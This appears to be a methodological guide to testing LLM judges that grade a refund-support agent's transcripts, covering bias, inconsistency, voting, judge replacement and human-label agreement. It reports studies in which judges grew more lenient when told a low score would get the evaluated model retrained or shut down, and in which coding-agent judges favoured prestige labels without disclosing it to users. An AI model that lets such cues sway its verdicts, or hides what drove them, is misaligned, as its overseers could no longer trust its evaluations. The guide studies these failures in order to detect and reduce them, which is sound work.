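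The five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested showed the opposite bias. Padding the better answer made all five judge it less favorably, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo judged it more favorably. The shop therefore can't assume that a long-winded agent will score too high. A newer judge might fail conversations in which the agent did everything right but wrote too much. That would be an error for a criterion such as "the agent answered every question".

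Formatting had a bigger effect than length in Soumik's study. Judges saw the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, GPT-4o scored 0.10 and the other four judges scored 0.40 to 0.76. Markdown might be easier to read, so two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Some chat windows don't display markdown, so a judge may reward a support agent for bold text that the customer sees as stray asterisks.

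Emotional tone caused the strongest bias in Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models, whose accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84% across the tone and padding tests. Some of these drops may reflect sound judgment, because the rewrites may have been less clear. The shop could avoid this doubt by adding one sentence, such as "I'm so sorry about all this!", and leaving the explanation unchanged.

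### Who wrote the answer

If the refund agent and its judge run on the same model, the judge may favour the agent's writing because it resembles the judge's own. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be the better one.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers, mostly difficult cases near that boundary, by quality. Their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

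Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often each model chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

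The baseline only partly removes general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does remove them. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge picks a consistent winner. It corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but not for a judge that favours numbered lists and also writes them. Such a judge would count as self-preferring even if it couldn't recognise its own work. The cause makes little difference to the shop, because an agent built on the same model would get an undeserved advantage either way.

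Other studies differ on how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own, ranking it an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant average self-preference across ten judges after allowing for differences between them. Part of the raw gap came from models such as GPT-5.5, whose work the other judges also scored highly. Together, these studies suggest that self-preference varies so much between models that an average is a poor guide to any one judge. The shop has to test the judge it uses, or choose one from a different family than its agent.

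A judge may also react to a name attached to the work. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two coding agents as judges, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four answers to each question, and a spreadsheet column named a different model as the author of each. The names were shuffled before every run. The agents then picked the best answer to each question. A fair judge would choose each name 25% of the time.

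Both agents chose answers more often when the label named a more capable model. They also preferred their own company's models, but less strongly. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over the Opus 3 label on general questions but not on proofs. Betley and colleagues checked 250 runs for each agent on each set of questions. In those runs, the text written for the user never mentioned a possible bias or the use of the labels. They didn't check the agents' reasoning or tool calls, so the agents may have mentioned the labels there.

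A user who read only the agents' reports would not have known about the bias, but it was easy to fix. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both Claude Code and Codex, while telling them to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed it only in Claude Code. The shop can go further and delete the model's name, the agent's version and its developers' names from the transcript before the judge sees it.

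### What surrounds the answer

A judge's prompt often contains information about the evaluation as well as the work being judged. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues added a sentence telling the judge what its verdicts would lead to, such as the evaluated model being retrained or shut down if it scored low. The 1,520 responses being judged stayed the same. Over 18,240 judgments by three judge models, the added sentence made the judges more lenient. The largest shift was a drop of 9.8 percentage points in the detection of unsafe content. That is a 30% relative drop, which implies that detection fell from about 33% to 23%. The judges' written reasoning never mentioned the added sentence, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed the bias.

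It's easy to write such a sentence by accident. A shop might tell its judge "these scores decide whether the new agent goes live" to encourage care, but the judge doesn't need that information to decide whether a customer agreed to $36.

Giving the judge tools to check the facts doesn't solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. In one case, an agent had to migrate a database of 200 rows. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there and gave the run a score of 0.99. Brown and colleagues then added a false note to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed all 200 rows but deferred to the expert, lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run.

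They repeated the experiment with four judges and five sets of tasks whose correct verdicts were known. Each judge graded every item three times without the note and three times with a note supporting the opposite verdict, and they used the majority verdict from each set of three. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. Unlike Lukassen and colleagues, they didn't subtract the changes that would occur if the judge simply graded the item again, and taking a majority of three reduces those changes but doesn't eliminate them. But chance probably explains little of the effect. For their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts, and adding one line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews cut that to 5%, which wouldn't have happened if most of the changes were random.

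A note claiming that there was an error had much more effect than one asking for a check. The effect was larger when the claim sounded certain or came from an expert, but even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five sets, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success.

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the judges' behaviour with and without the note. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges under study. The panel found that in 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated much as before, reached the correct conclusion and then overruled itself, rather than simply copying the note. For both judges, longer investigations were associated with more overturned verdicts, so telling such a judge to investigate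 more is unlikely to help.

Transcripts of support conversations often contain notes like this, such as a cheaper model's tag ("possible policy breach") or a supervisor's comment ("agent handled this well"). The shop should remove these notes before grading. If the judge needs to check for a particular risk, the shop can put a question in the prompt ("Did the customer agree to the amount?") rather than an answer.

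Earlier scores can have the same effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that ratings on a scale with a maximum of 5 tended to fall when the judge's prompt included a previous score. This could happen without any bias towards low ratings, because a rating near 5 has little room to rise, so anything that makes the judge more erratic will lower the average. The falls were larger near the top of the scale in a simple analysis, but ratings away from the top still fell by an average of 0.227 points (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the scale's limit doesn't fully explain the effect. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings hardly moved, so not every judge showed the effect.

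Pass/fail verdicts have the same limit. Suppose the judge passes 90 of 100 conversations, and an edit makes it reverse a random 10% of its verdicts. On average, nine passes become fails and one fail becomes a pass, so the pass rate drops from 90% to 82%. The judge would seem stricter, when in fact the edit had made it less reliable. To tell the two apart, the shop can compare the share of passes that changed with the share of fails that changed. Here, both are 10%. A stricter judge would reverse a larger share of its passes than of its fails.

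### Damaging a correct transcript

The tests so far make changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, so a judge that passed everything would do very well on them. The shop therefore also needs tests with changes that should turn a pass into a fail.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes a way to build such tests without human labels. It starts from a correct transcript and damages it, so that the right verdict is known in advance: the original is better. For agents, KC lists nine kinds of damage:

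- giving a tool a wrong value, leaving out a required one or adding a meaningless one
- replacing a tool's name with another, or inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- changing the result that a tool returned
- removing a step, cutting the transcript off halfway or padding it with repeated steps

The padded transcript tests whether the judge favors longer transcripts even when the extra steps achieve nothing, a bias specific to grading agents. The invented tool call and the wrong values test whether the judge's grade depends on the tool calls at all or only on a confident closing message.

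KC reports results only for text, not agent transcripts, and only for one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, with ten original answers in each of four languages. In English, the judge preferred the intact answer 81.5% of the time, but it chose the same answer in both orders for only 63% of pairs. In Swahili, it chose the same answer in both orders for 48% of pairs. The samples are tiny, but a shop that serves customers in several languages should run its bias tests in each of them.

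The method needs some adjustment for a pass/fail judge. A redundant step makes a transcript worse in a comparison, but the transcript should still pass because the step doesn't break any of the shop's rules. So each damaging edit has to violate a particular criterion. The shop can pair it with a harmless edit to the same part of the conversation.

| Criterion | Damage that should cause a fail | Edit that should change nothing |
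|---|---|---|
| The customer agreed to the amount before the refund call | Move the refund call to before the customer's reply | Change "Yes, go ahead" to "Sure, please do" |
| What the agent said about the rules matches the policy | Change "30 days from delivery" to "30 days from purchase" | State the correct rule in other words |
| The agent gave the reason for a smaller refund | Replace the restocking fee with a delivery charge that didn't apply | Put the correct reason in bold |
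| The agent answered every question about the refund | Delete one answer | Repeat an answer |

Deleting the messages from before the refund call makes another useful test, because the judge should then answer "unknown" on the customer's agreement.

Suppose the judge passes 15 of 50 conversations in which the refund call comes too early. It is missing some breaches, and the shop can check whether the prompt presents tool calls and messages in a clear order. But the 30% miss rate doesn't apply to real conversations, where breaches may be harder to spot than a plainly misplaced refund call. KC acknowledges that the method doesn't cover subtler faults, and only human labels on real conversations can show how often the judge misses them.

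Someone should also read the damaged transcripts before using them. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in Turkish and English that paired factual answers with false ones written by a model. A limit on output length had cut some false answers to a few words. These faulty items produced a statistically robust 32-point effect unrelated to the bias under study. A script that moves refund calls could also fail unnoticed, for example by leaving the call where it was in every conversation with two refunds.

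### Comparing remedies

The easiest remedy for most of these biases is to keep irrelevant information from the judge. Evaluators can delete names, earlier scores, reviewers' notes and any mention of consequences, and they can convert markdown to plain text. They can't delete the agent's tone or the length of its messages, so they need a different approach for those.

Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges. The most successful, called Combined Budget, had the judge score five criteria and reason step by step before choosing between two answers. The strategy then repeated this with the answers swapped and declared a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Flash reached 71.0%, the highest agreement in the study, for about a tenth of a cent per evaluation.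 Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. Swapping alone raised Flash's by 4.7 points, although that gain wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed only small gains, which could be due to chance.

These figures measure agreement with people, so they don't show that a judge is unbiased. People sometimes call a tie, and declaring a tie after a disagreement may help a judge match those labels without making it less sensitive to style. The swap also doesn't help a judge that sees one conversation at a time. The shop can still use the request for evidence on each criterion before the verdict.

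To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues replaced overall scores with separate choices between two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer the judge chose on most of these criteria won. They reasoned that a familiar style would influence five specific choices less than one general impression. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Using a judge from another model family is a simpler precaution, as long as it grades equally well.

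Replacing the judge may do less to reduce other biases. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A gushing apology that misleads one judge may therefore also mislead its replacement.

A remedy for bias can also prevent useful corrections. In Brown and colleagues' false-note experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had originally graded some items incorrectly, and the note happened to point to the right answer. After seeing the note, the judge corrected 30% of these verdicts. The instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also cut these corrections to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement reduced harmful changes only to 16%.

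The lost corrections matter little to the shop, which can delete reviewers' notes. The choice is harder for a team whose notes contain facts the judge can't find elsewhere, such as what the customer said on the phone. That team could cut only the opinions from the transcript, deleting "agent followed policy" but keeping "customer agreed to $36 by phone at 14:10".

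## Measuring and reducing inconsistency

A judge is inconsistent when it gives different verdicts on the same conversation. This makes single verdicts unreliable and small changes in the shop's score hard to interpret, though it may not push the score in one direction as bias does. Randomness in the judge model can change a verdict, and so can a change to the prompt's wording, the text's layout or the rating scale, or a switch to a newer model. These causes need different remedies, so the shop has to test for them separately.

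### The agent varies too

Suppose the shop runs its agent on the same tasks twice and the pass rate falls from 90% to 88%. The agent may have handled some customers differently the second time, so the judge may not have caused the drop. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

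The shop can measure the judge's inconsistency separately from the agent's by saving its transcripts and grading the same ones again. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, scores from fresh runs had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Regrading the same transcripts gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. These figures are rough because there were only three runs of each kind, but they suggest that a judge can add about as much variation as the agent does.

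### Repeating the same request

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely word. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same answers at that setting. The chance that two runs disagreed about an item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cause may be that cloud services process requests in batches, which can change how calculations are rounded, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

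The changes in verdict were concentrated in a few items. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times for 87.5% of items. On the remaining items, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Much of this noise cancelled out in the averages, and Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five in every run. Sonnet 4.5's top three, however, differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. A shop that needs only an overall pass rate can therefore tolerate more inconsistency than one that uses individual verdicts, for example to decide which customers to phone after a failed conversation.

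### Changing the wording or the scale

Measuring the effect of rewording a prompt requires subtracting the changes that repeating the same prompt would cause, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their bias tests. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this for 25 judges and 880 items, using pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

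On average, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 points when judges chose the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 when they chose the better answer and 5.7 when they checked facts. Agreement fell by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but much of that drop came from the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points, which is another argument for the shop's pass/fail verdicts.

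Rewording a prompt can seem to have little effect on a judge whose answers already vary when the same prompt is repeated. On coherence, DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 67.0% of the time on a plain repeat and 61.6% after rewording, a drop of only 5.4 points. Llama 3 8B's agreement fell from 100% to 66.8%. DeepSeek had much less agreement to lose, so its small drop isn't a sign of stability. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues drew no conclusions about the effect of wording when a judge's repeat agreement was below 90%.

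The software around the judge also affects its consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with itself on repeated coherence judgments was 99.8% through direct requests but 68.4% inside an agent program that sent 50 items at a time. The shop should test its judge in the setup it uses for scoring.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied a case closer to the refund shop's, in which judges check agent transcripts against a written safety policy. They reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning hadn't changed. Rewording changed verdicts more often than rerunning the judge with the same wording did, by up to 9.1 percentage points. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive edit was moving exceptions from the rules they qualified to a section at the start. For the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts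 than rerunning did. If the shop's policy team reorganises the refund policy, the judge needs retesting even if no rule has changed.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe an open-source tool from RAND, a US research organisation, that automates many of these tests. It starts from existing examples and produces variants of them:

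- exact duplicates
- the same text with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation
- paraphrases, and longer or shorter versions with the same meaning
- versions rewritten so that the correct verdict is the opposite
- new examples aimed at each score on a rating scale
- agent transcripts edited message by message, either to break the rubric or to satisfy it

A reviewer can accept, edit or reject each variant before the judge grades it.

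Dev and colleagues used the tool to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. None was reliable on every benchmark. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score on three of the four benchmarks, averaged over the four models.

| Variant | Student essays (scored 1–6) | Harmful content (yes/no) | Security misuse (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 38% | 68% | 83% |
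| New layout (three kinds) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Opposite verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce judges' reliability more than paraphrasing does, except on the misuse benchmark. That conclusion is doubtful for the essays, because judges gave the expected score to only 38% of unchanged duplicates. Judges' low accuracy on new layouts therefore can't be attributed to layout alone. The measure also mixes inconsistency with ordinary mistakes, because it compares each verdict with the expected score rather than with the judge's own earlier verdict. Most tests used only 10 to 16 items.

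The fourth benchmark used agent transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet as a judge because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. Before the judges graded the transcripts, reviewers changed messages in 14 of the 16 that contained planted violations. Three judges each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Opus caught 11. Gemini wrongly failed four of the 16 transcripts edited to comply, and the other judges wrongly failed one each.

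### A test for the refund judge

The shop can run its own version with little more than a script:

1. Save 100 random transcripts, along with the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings.
2. Grade each transcript five times on each of the four judged criteria, which takes 2,000 calls. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.
3. For each criterion, count the transcripts whose verdict changed and the share of pairs of runs that disagreed. Five runs make ten pairs, so a 4–1 split gives four disagreements and a 3–2 split gives six.
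4. Reword the prompt without changing its meaning, grade everything five more times, and count disagreements between the old wording and the new.
5. Read the transcripts with unstable verdicts.

Counting by criterion matters because stability varies. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges agreed fairly well on whether a response refused a violent request, but poorly on its cultural sensitivity. Suppose the shop gets these results:

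| Criterion | Transcripts with a changed verdict | Disagreement, same wording | Disagreement, old and new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer agreed to the amount | 14 | 7% | 8% |
| Statements about the rules match the policy | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| The agent gave the reason for a smaller refund | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| The agent answered every question | 10 | 5% | 6% |

The judge's grades on the first criterion vary even when nothing changes. The new wording adds only one point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 100 transcripts. Grades on the second criterion are stable until the prompt changes, so the shop should look for the phrase that the judge interprets differently.

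### Finding an ambiguous criterion

The shop now reads the 14 transcripts on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts about whether the customer had agreed. In nine of them, the agent had asked, "Shall I refund $36 to your card, or would you prefer $40 in store credit?" and the customer had replied, "Yes please." The criterion accepts a yes when the agent asks whether to go ahead, but it doesn't cover a yes to a choice between two options. The judge passes some of these conversations and fails others because the criterion supports both verdicts. The shop can add a sentence: "If the agent offered a choice, the customer must have picked the refund."

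The other five may have a different explanation, such as the judge sometimes overlooking a message in a long transcript. Weng and colleagues found that 18% to 43% of the changed vercdicts came from harmless rewording of the policy in clear cases, where people gave the same label under a strict and a lenient reading. Rewriting a criterion won't help much in such cases.

The shop should repeat the test after any rewrite, on both old and new transcripts. When Han and Kim had a model clarify disputed criteria for news summaries, two small judges became more consistent across repeat runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 became less consistent.

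Stable verdicts don't prove that a rubric is clear, either. In one test in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), an answer could win only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In 577 comparisons, a judge chose a winner that this rule didn't support, and chose it again when the answers were swapped. Each time, it decided by counting which answer met more criteria, which the rule prohibited. A judge can fill a gap in the shop's rubric just as consistently, and repeat runs won't reveal the gap.

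### What voting can fix

Suppose three judges each get 20% of conversations wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

If all three have the same blind spots, they fail on the same conversations and the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

Running one judge several times reduces random variation but doesn't correct the errors it makes consistently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models compare 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, it took 11 votes for a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50, which may itself be wrong.

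*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measured the accuracy of repeated votes from the same judge on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Qwen3 1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors, which is 1 when votes always fail together, was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent.

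Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a mixed panel is worth. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were related, and the answer most often given by 100 people counted as correct. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

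A panel can still help when its judges make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check product data. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but they still beat every single judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so the shop would probably gain more by adding a judge from a second family than by adding a second prompt. It needs human labels to find out whether the two judges together beat the better one alone.

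Debate is another way to combine judges. Yang, Hou and Yang let two judges respond to each other for up to three rounds on LLMBar. Pairing Qwen3 1.7B with a much stronger judge raised accuracy by 29 to 32 points between the first round and the final decision, while pairs of similar ability gained at most 5. But Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% after debating, slightly below the 90.0% that GLM-5.1 scored alone. The weaker judge may have just adopted the stronger one's answers.

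Another problem with the debate results is that the software filled in verdicts it couldn't read. It recorded "A" for an unreadable first verdict and repeated the judge's previous verdict for an unreadable later one. The researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much from these substitutions.

### Why a new judge changes the score

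Yang, Hou and Yang also tested the effects of replacing one judge model with another. They compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. The judges graded LLMBar, 894 general response pairs from PandaLM, 1,997 response pairs from Chatbot Arena and 200 answers to technical questions.

Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, with a smaller gain on Chatbot Arena. No other move to a larger model or newer release made a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy on the technical answers fell from 59.5% with the smallest Qwen3 to 53.0% with the largest, but with 200 answers that drop could be chance. No judge was best on all four datasets.

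Stronger judges still showed position bias, but less of it. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's.

If the shop's pass rate changes after it switches judges, the agent's work may be the same. The new judge may make fewer mistakes, have different biases or struggle with different conversations. The software may also interpret the new judge's replies differently. For example, if the new judge writes "PASSED" where the old one wrote "PASS", a script that treats every unfamiliar reply as a fail will lower the pass rate.

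Teams often assume that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this on machine-learning research proposals and found three different patterns:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones higher.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one.

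Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If scores shift uniformly, a team can adjust for the shift. If the order of items changes, the team has to regrade the old work with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge's scores no longer separate good work from bad, the team shouldn't use it at all. They suggest identifying the kind of change before the switch, with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items.

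The refund shop can use its 100 saved transcripts for this. Suppose the old judge passes 90 of them on one criterion and the new judge passes 88. Two passes may have become fails, or seven passes may have become fails while five fails became passes. The new pass rate is 88% in both cases, but in the second the judges disagree on 12 transcripts instead of two. If that is more disagreement than rerunning the same judge would produce, someone should read those 12, since the shop can't tell from the verdicts alone which judge is right.

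## Labelling a small human sample and measuring agreement

The tests so far compare a judge's verdicts with one another, or with deliberately damaged transcripts. To learn how often the judge is wrong about real conversations, the shop needs people to label some of them. Two hundred labels can expose a serious fault, but only if the shop chooses the conversations fairly and keeps the judge's verdicts from influencing the labels.

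### Choosing the conversations

The simplest method is to draw 200 conversations at random from the same period and agent version as the 1,000 the judge will score. The judge's error rates on the sample are then fair estimates of its error rates on the rest.

A random sample may contain few examples of a less common case. If 20% of refunds involve a restocking fee, the shop can expect only about 40 of them in a random sample of 200 conversations. It could instead draw 100 with a fee and 100 without, which is called stratified sampling. Any overall figure must then give each conversation without a fee four times the weight of one with a fee, because it represents four times as many conversations.

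Husain and Shankar suggest other ways to pick conversations, such as reading the longest ones or those that drew complaints. These help a team discover new kinds of failure, but they work poorly for measuring a judge, because a breach that made a customer complain is probably easier to spot than one nobody noticed.

The shop also needs labelled conversations to improve the judge's prompt, and it must keep these separate from the 200. It could use the 100 transcripts from its consistency test. If it tuned the prompt on the 200 instead, adding a sentence for each breach the judge had missed, the judge would do well on those 200 whether or not it had improved on any others. Husain and Shankar recommend measuring the judge on a held-out test set and having a person check every label in it, because a model that helps with labelling can make mistakes too. If the shop later changes the prompt because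 of something it saw in the test set, it needs new test conversations.

### Labelling them

A workable procedure for two reviewers who know the refund policy is:

1. Both label the same 20 conversations from the tuning set, compare their answers, and reword the criterion where they read it differently.
2. They label the 200 test conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each labels 75 alone, and both independently label the remaining 50.
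3. If they disagree about one of the 50, they discuss it with the written criterion in front of them. If they still disagree, the manager responsible for the refund policy decides.
4. The shop saves the original labels along with the final ones, and only then looks at what the judge said.

That makes 250 labels for the test set, or about 83 hours at 20 minutes per transcript.

The second step matters because a reviewer who has just read "Pass: the customer said OK" may look for reasons to agree. In *GRID* (2026), a study of extracting facts from security reports, three reviewers recorded whether they agreed with the judge on 378 items. They agreed with 86% of its verdicts, but they may sometimes have gone along with the verdict on the screen, and we can't tell from the results how often that happened. Husain and Shankar like labelling tools that display automatic scores, which makes sense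 when someone is looking for bugs, but the shop should hide those scores for the 200.

A reviewer who can't see the judge's verdicts can still be biased. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), one author labelled 720 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 98.8% of them. The researchers warn that this author knew the study's hypotheses, and they encourage others to repeat the check with several reviewers. At the shop, the engineer who wrote the judge's prompt shouldn't be the only person labelling.

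The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers has to be set before anyone sees the judge's verdicts. Otherwise the reviewers may use those verdicts to break ties, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### Four figures from one table

Suppose the criterion is that the customer agreed to the amount before the refund call. People pass 140 of the 200 conversations and fail 60, and no transcript has missing messages. The judge passes 133 of the 140 conversations that people passed and 18 of the 60 that they failed.

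| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 133 | 18 | 151 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 42 | 49 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 133 + 42 = 175 conversations, or **87.5%**.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the judge's verdicts had nothing to do with the conversations. People pass 70% and the judge passes 75.5%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those pass rates would match in

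0.70 × 0.755 + 0.30 × 0.245 = 0.602

of cases, or about 60%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.875 − 0.602) / (1 − 0.602) ≈ **0.69**.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement can mean a kappa near 0.48, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.

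Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two other figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of conversations people pass that the judge also passes, here 133/140 = **95%**.
- Specificity is the share of conversations people fail that the judge also fails, here 42/60 = **70%**.

So the judge lets through three in ten refunds that the customer hadn't agreed to. The overall agreement doesn't show this because it averages sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of passes and fails: 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%.

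As the agent improves, overall agreement becomes a worse measure of how well the judge catches breaches. If 95% of conversations deserved a pass, the same judge would agree with people about 94% of the time and still miss three breaches in ten. A judge that passed everything would agree 95% of the time while catching no breaches. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers.

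The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, so kappa would reveal the problem. But kappa can also be low for a good judge when nearly all the labels are the same. If 95% of conversations deserved a pass, the refund judge's kappa would fall from 0.69 to about 0.50, even though its sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because most of the items in its validation sets had the same expected answer. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK wouldn't help the shop much. For pass/fail verdicts it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it would rise from 0.75 to about 0.88 and hide the missed breaches just as raw agreement does. The shop can report kappa so that others can compare it with their own results, but it should use sensitivity and specificity to decide whether to trust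 the judge.

Agreement should also be calculated for each criterion, because a high overall figure can hide a criterion on which the judges do badly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

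### How far to trust the 70%

The specificity rests on only 60 conversations. When Lee and colleagues calculate uncertainty, they add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to counts like these, an adjustment for small samples. For the refund judge, that gives (42 + 1) / (60 + 2) = 0.694, and a 95% interval of

0.694 ± 1.96 × √(0.694 × 0.306 / 62), or about 58% to 81%.

The judge could be missing between a fifth and two-fifths of the breaches. The same calculation for sensitivity, which rests on 140 conversations, gives a much narrower interval of 91% to 98%. Having the judge grade thousands more conversations wouldn't narrow either interval, because the uncertainty comes from the number of human labels.

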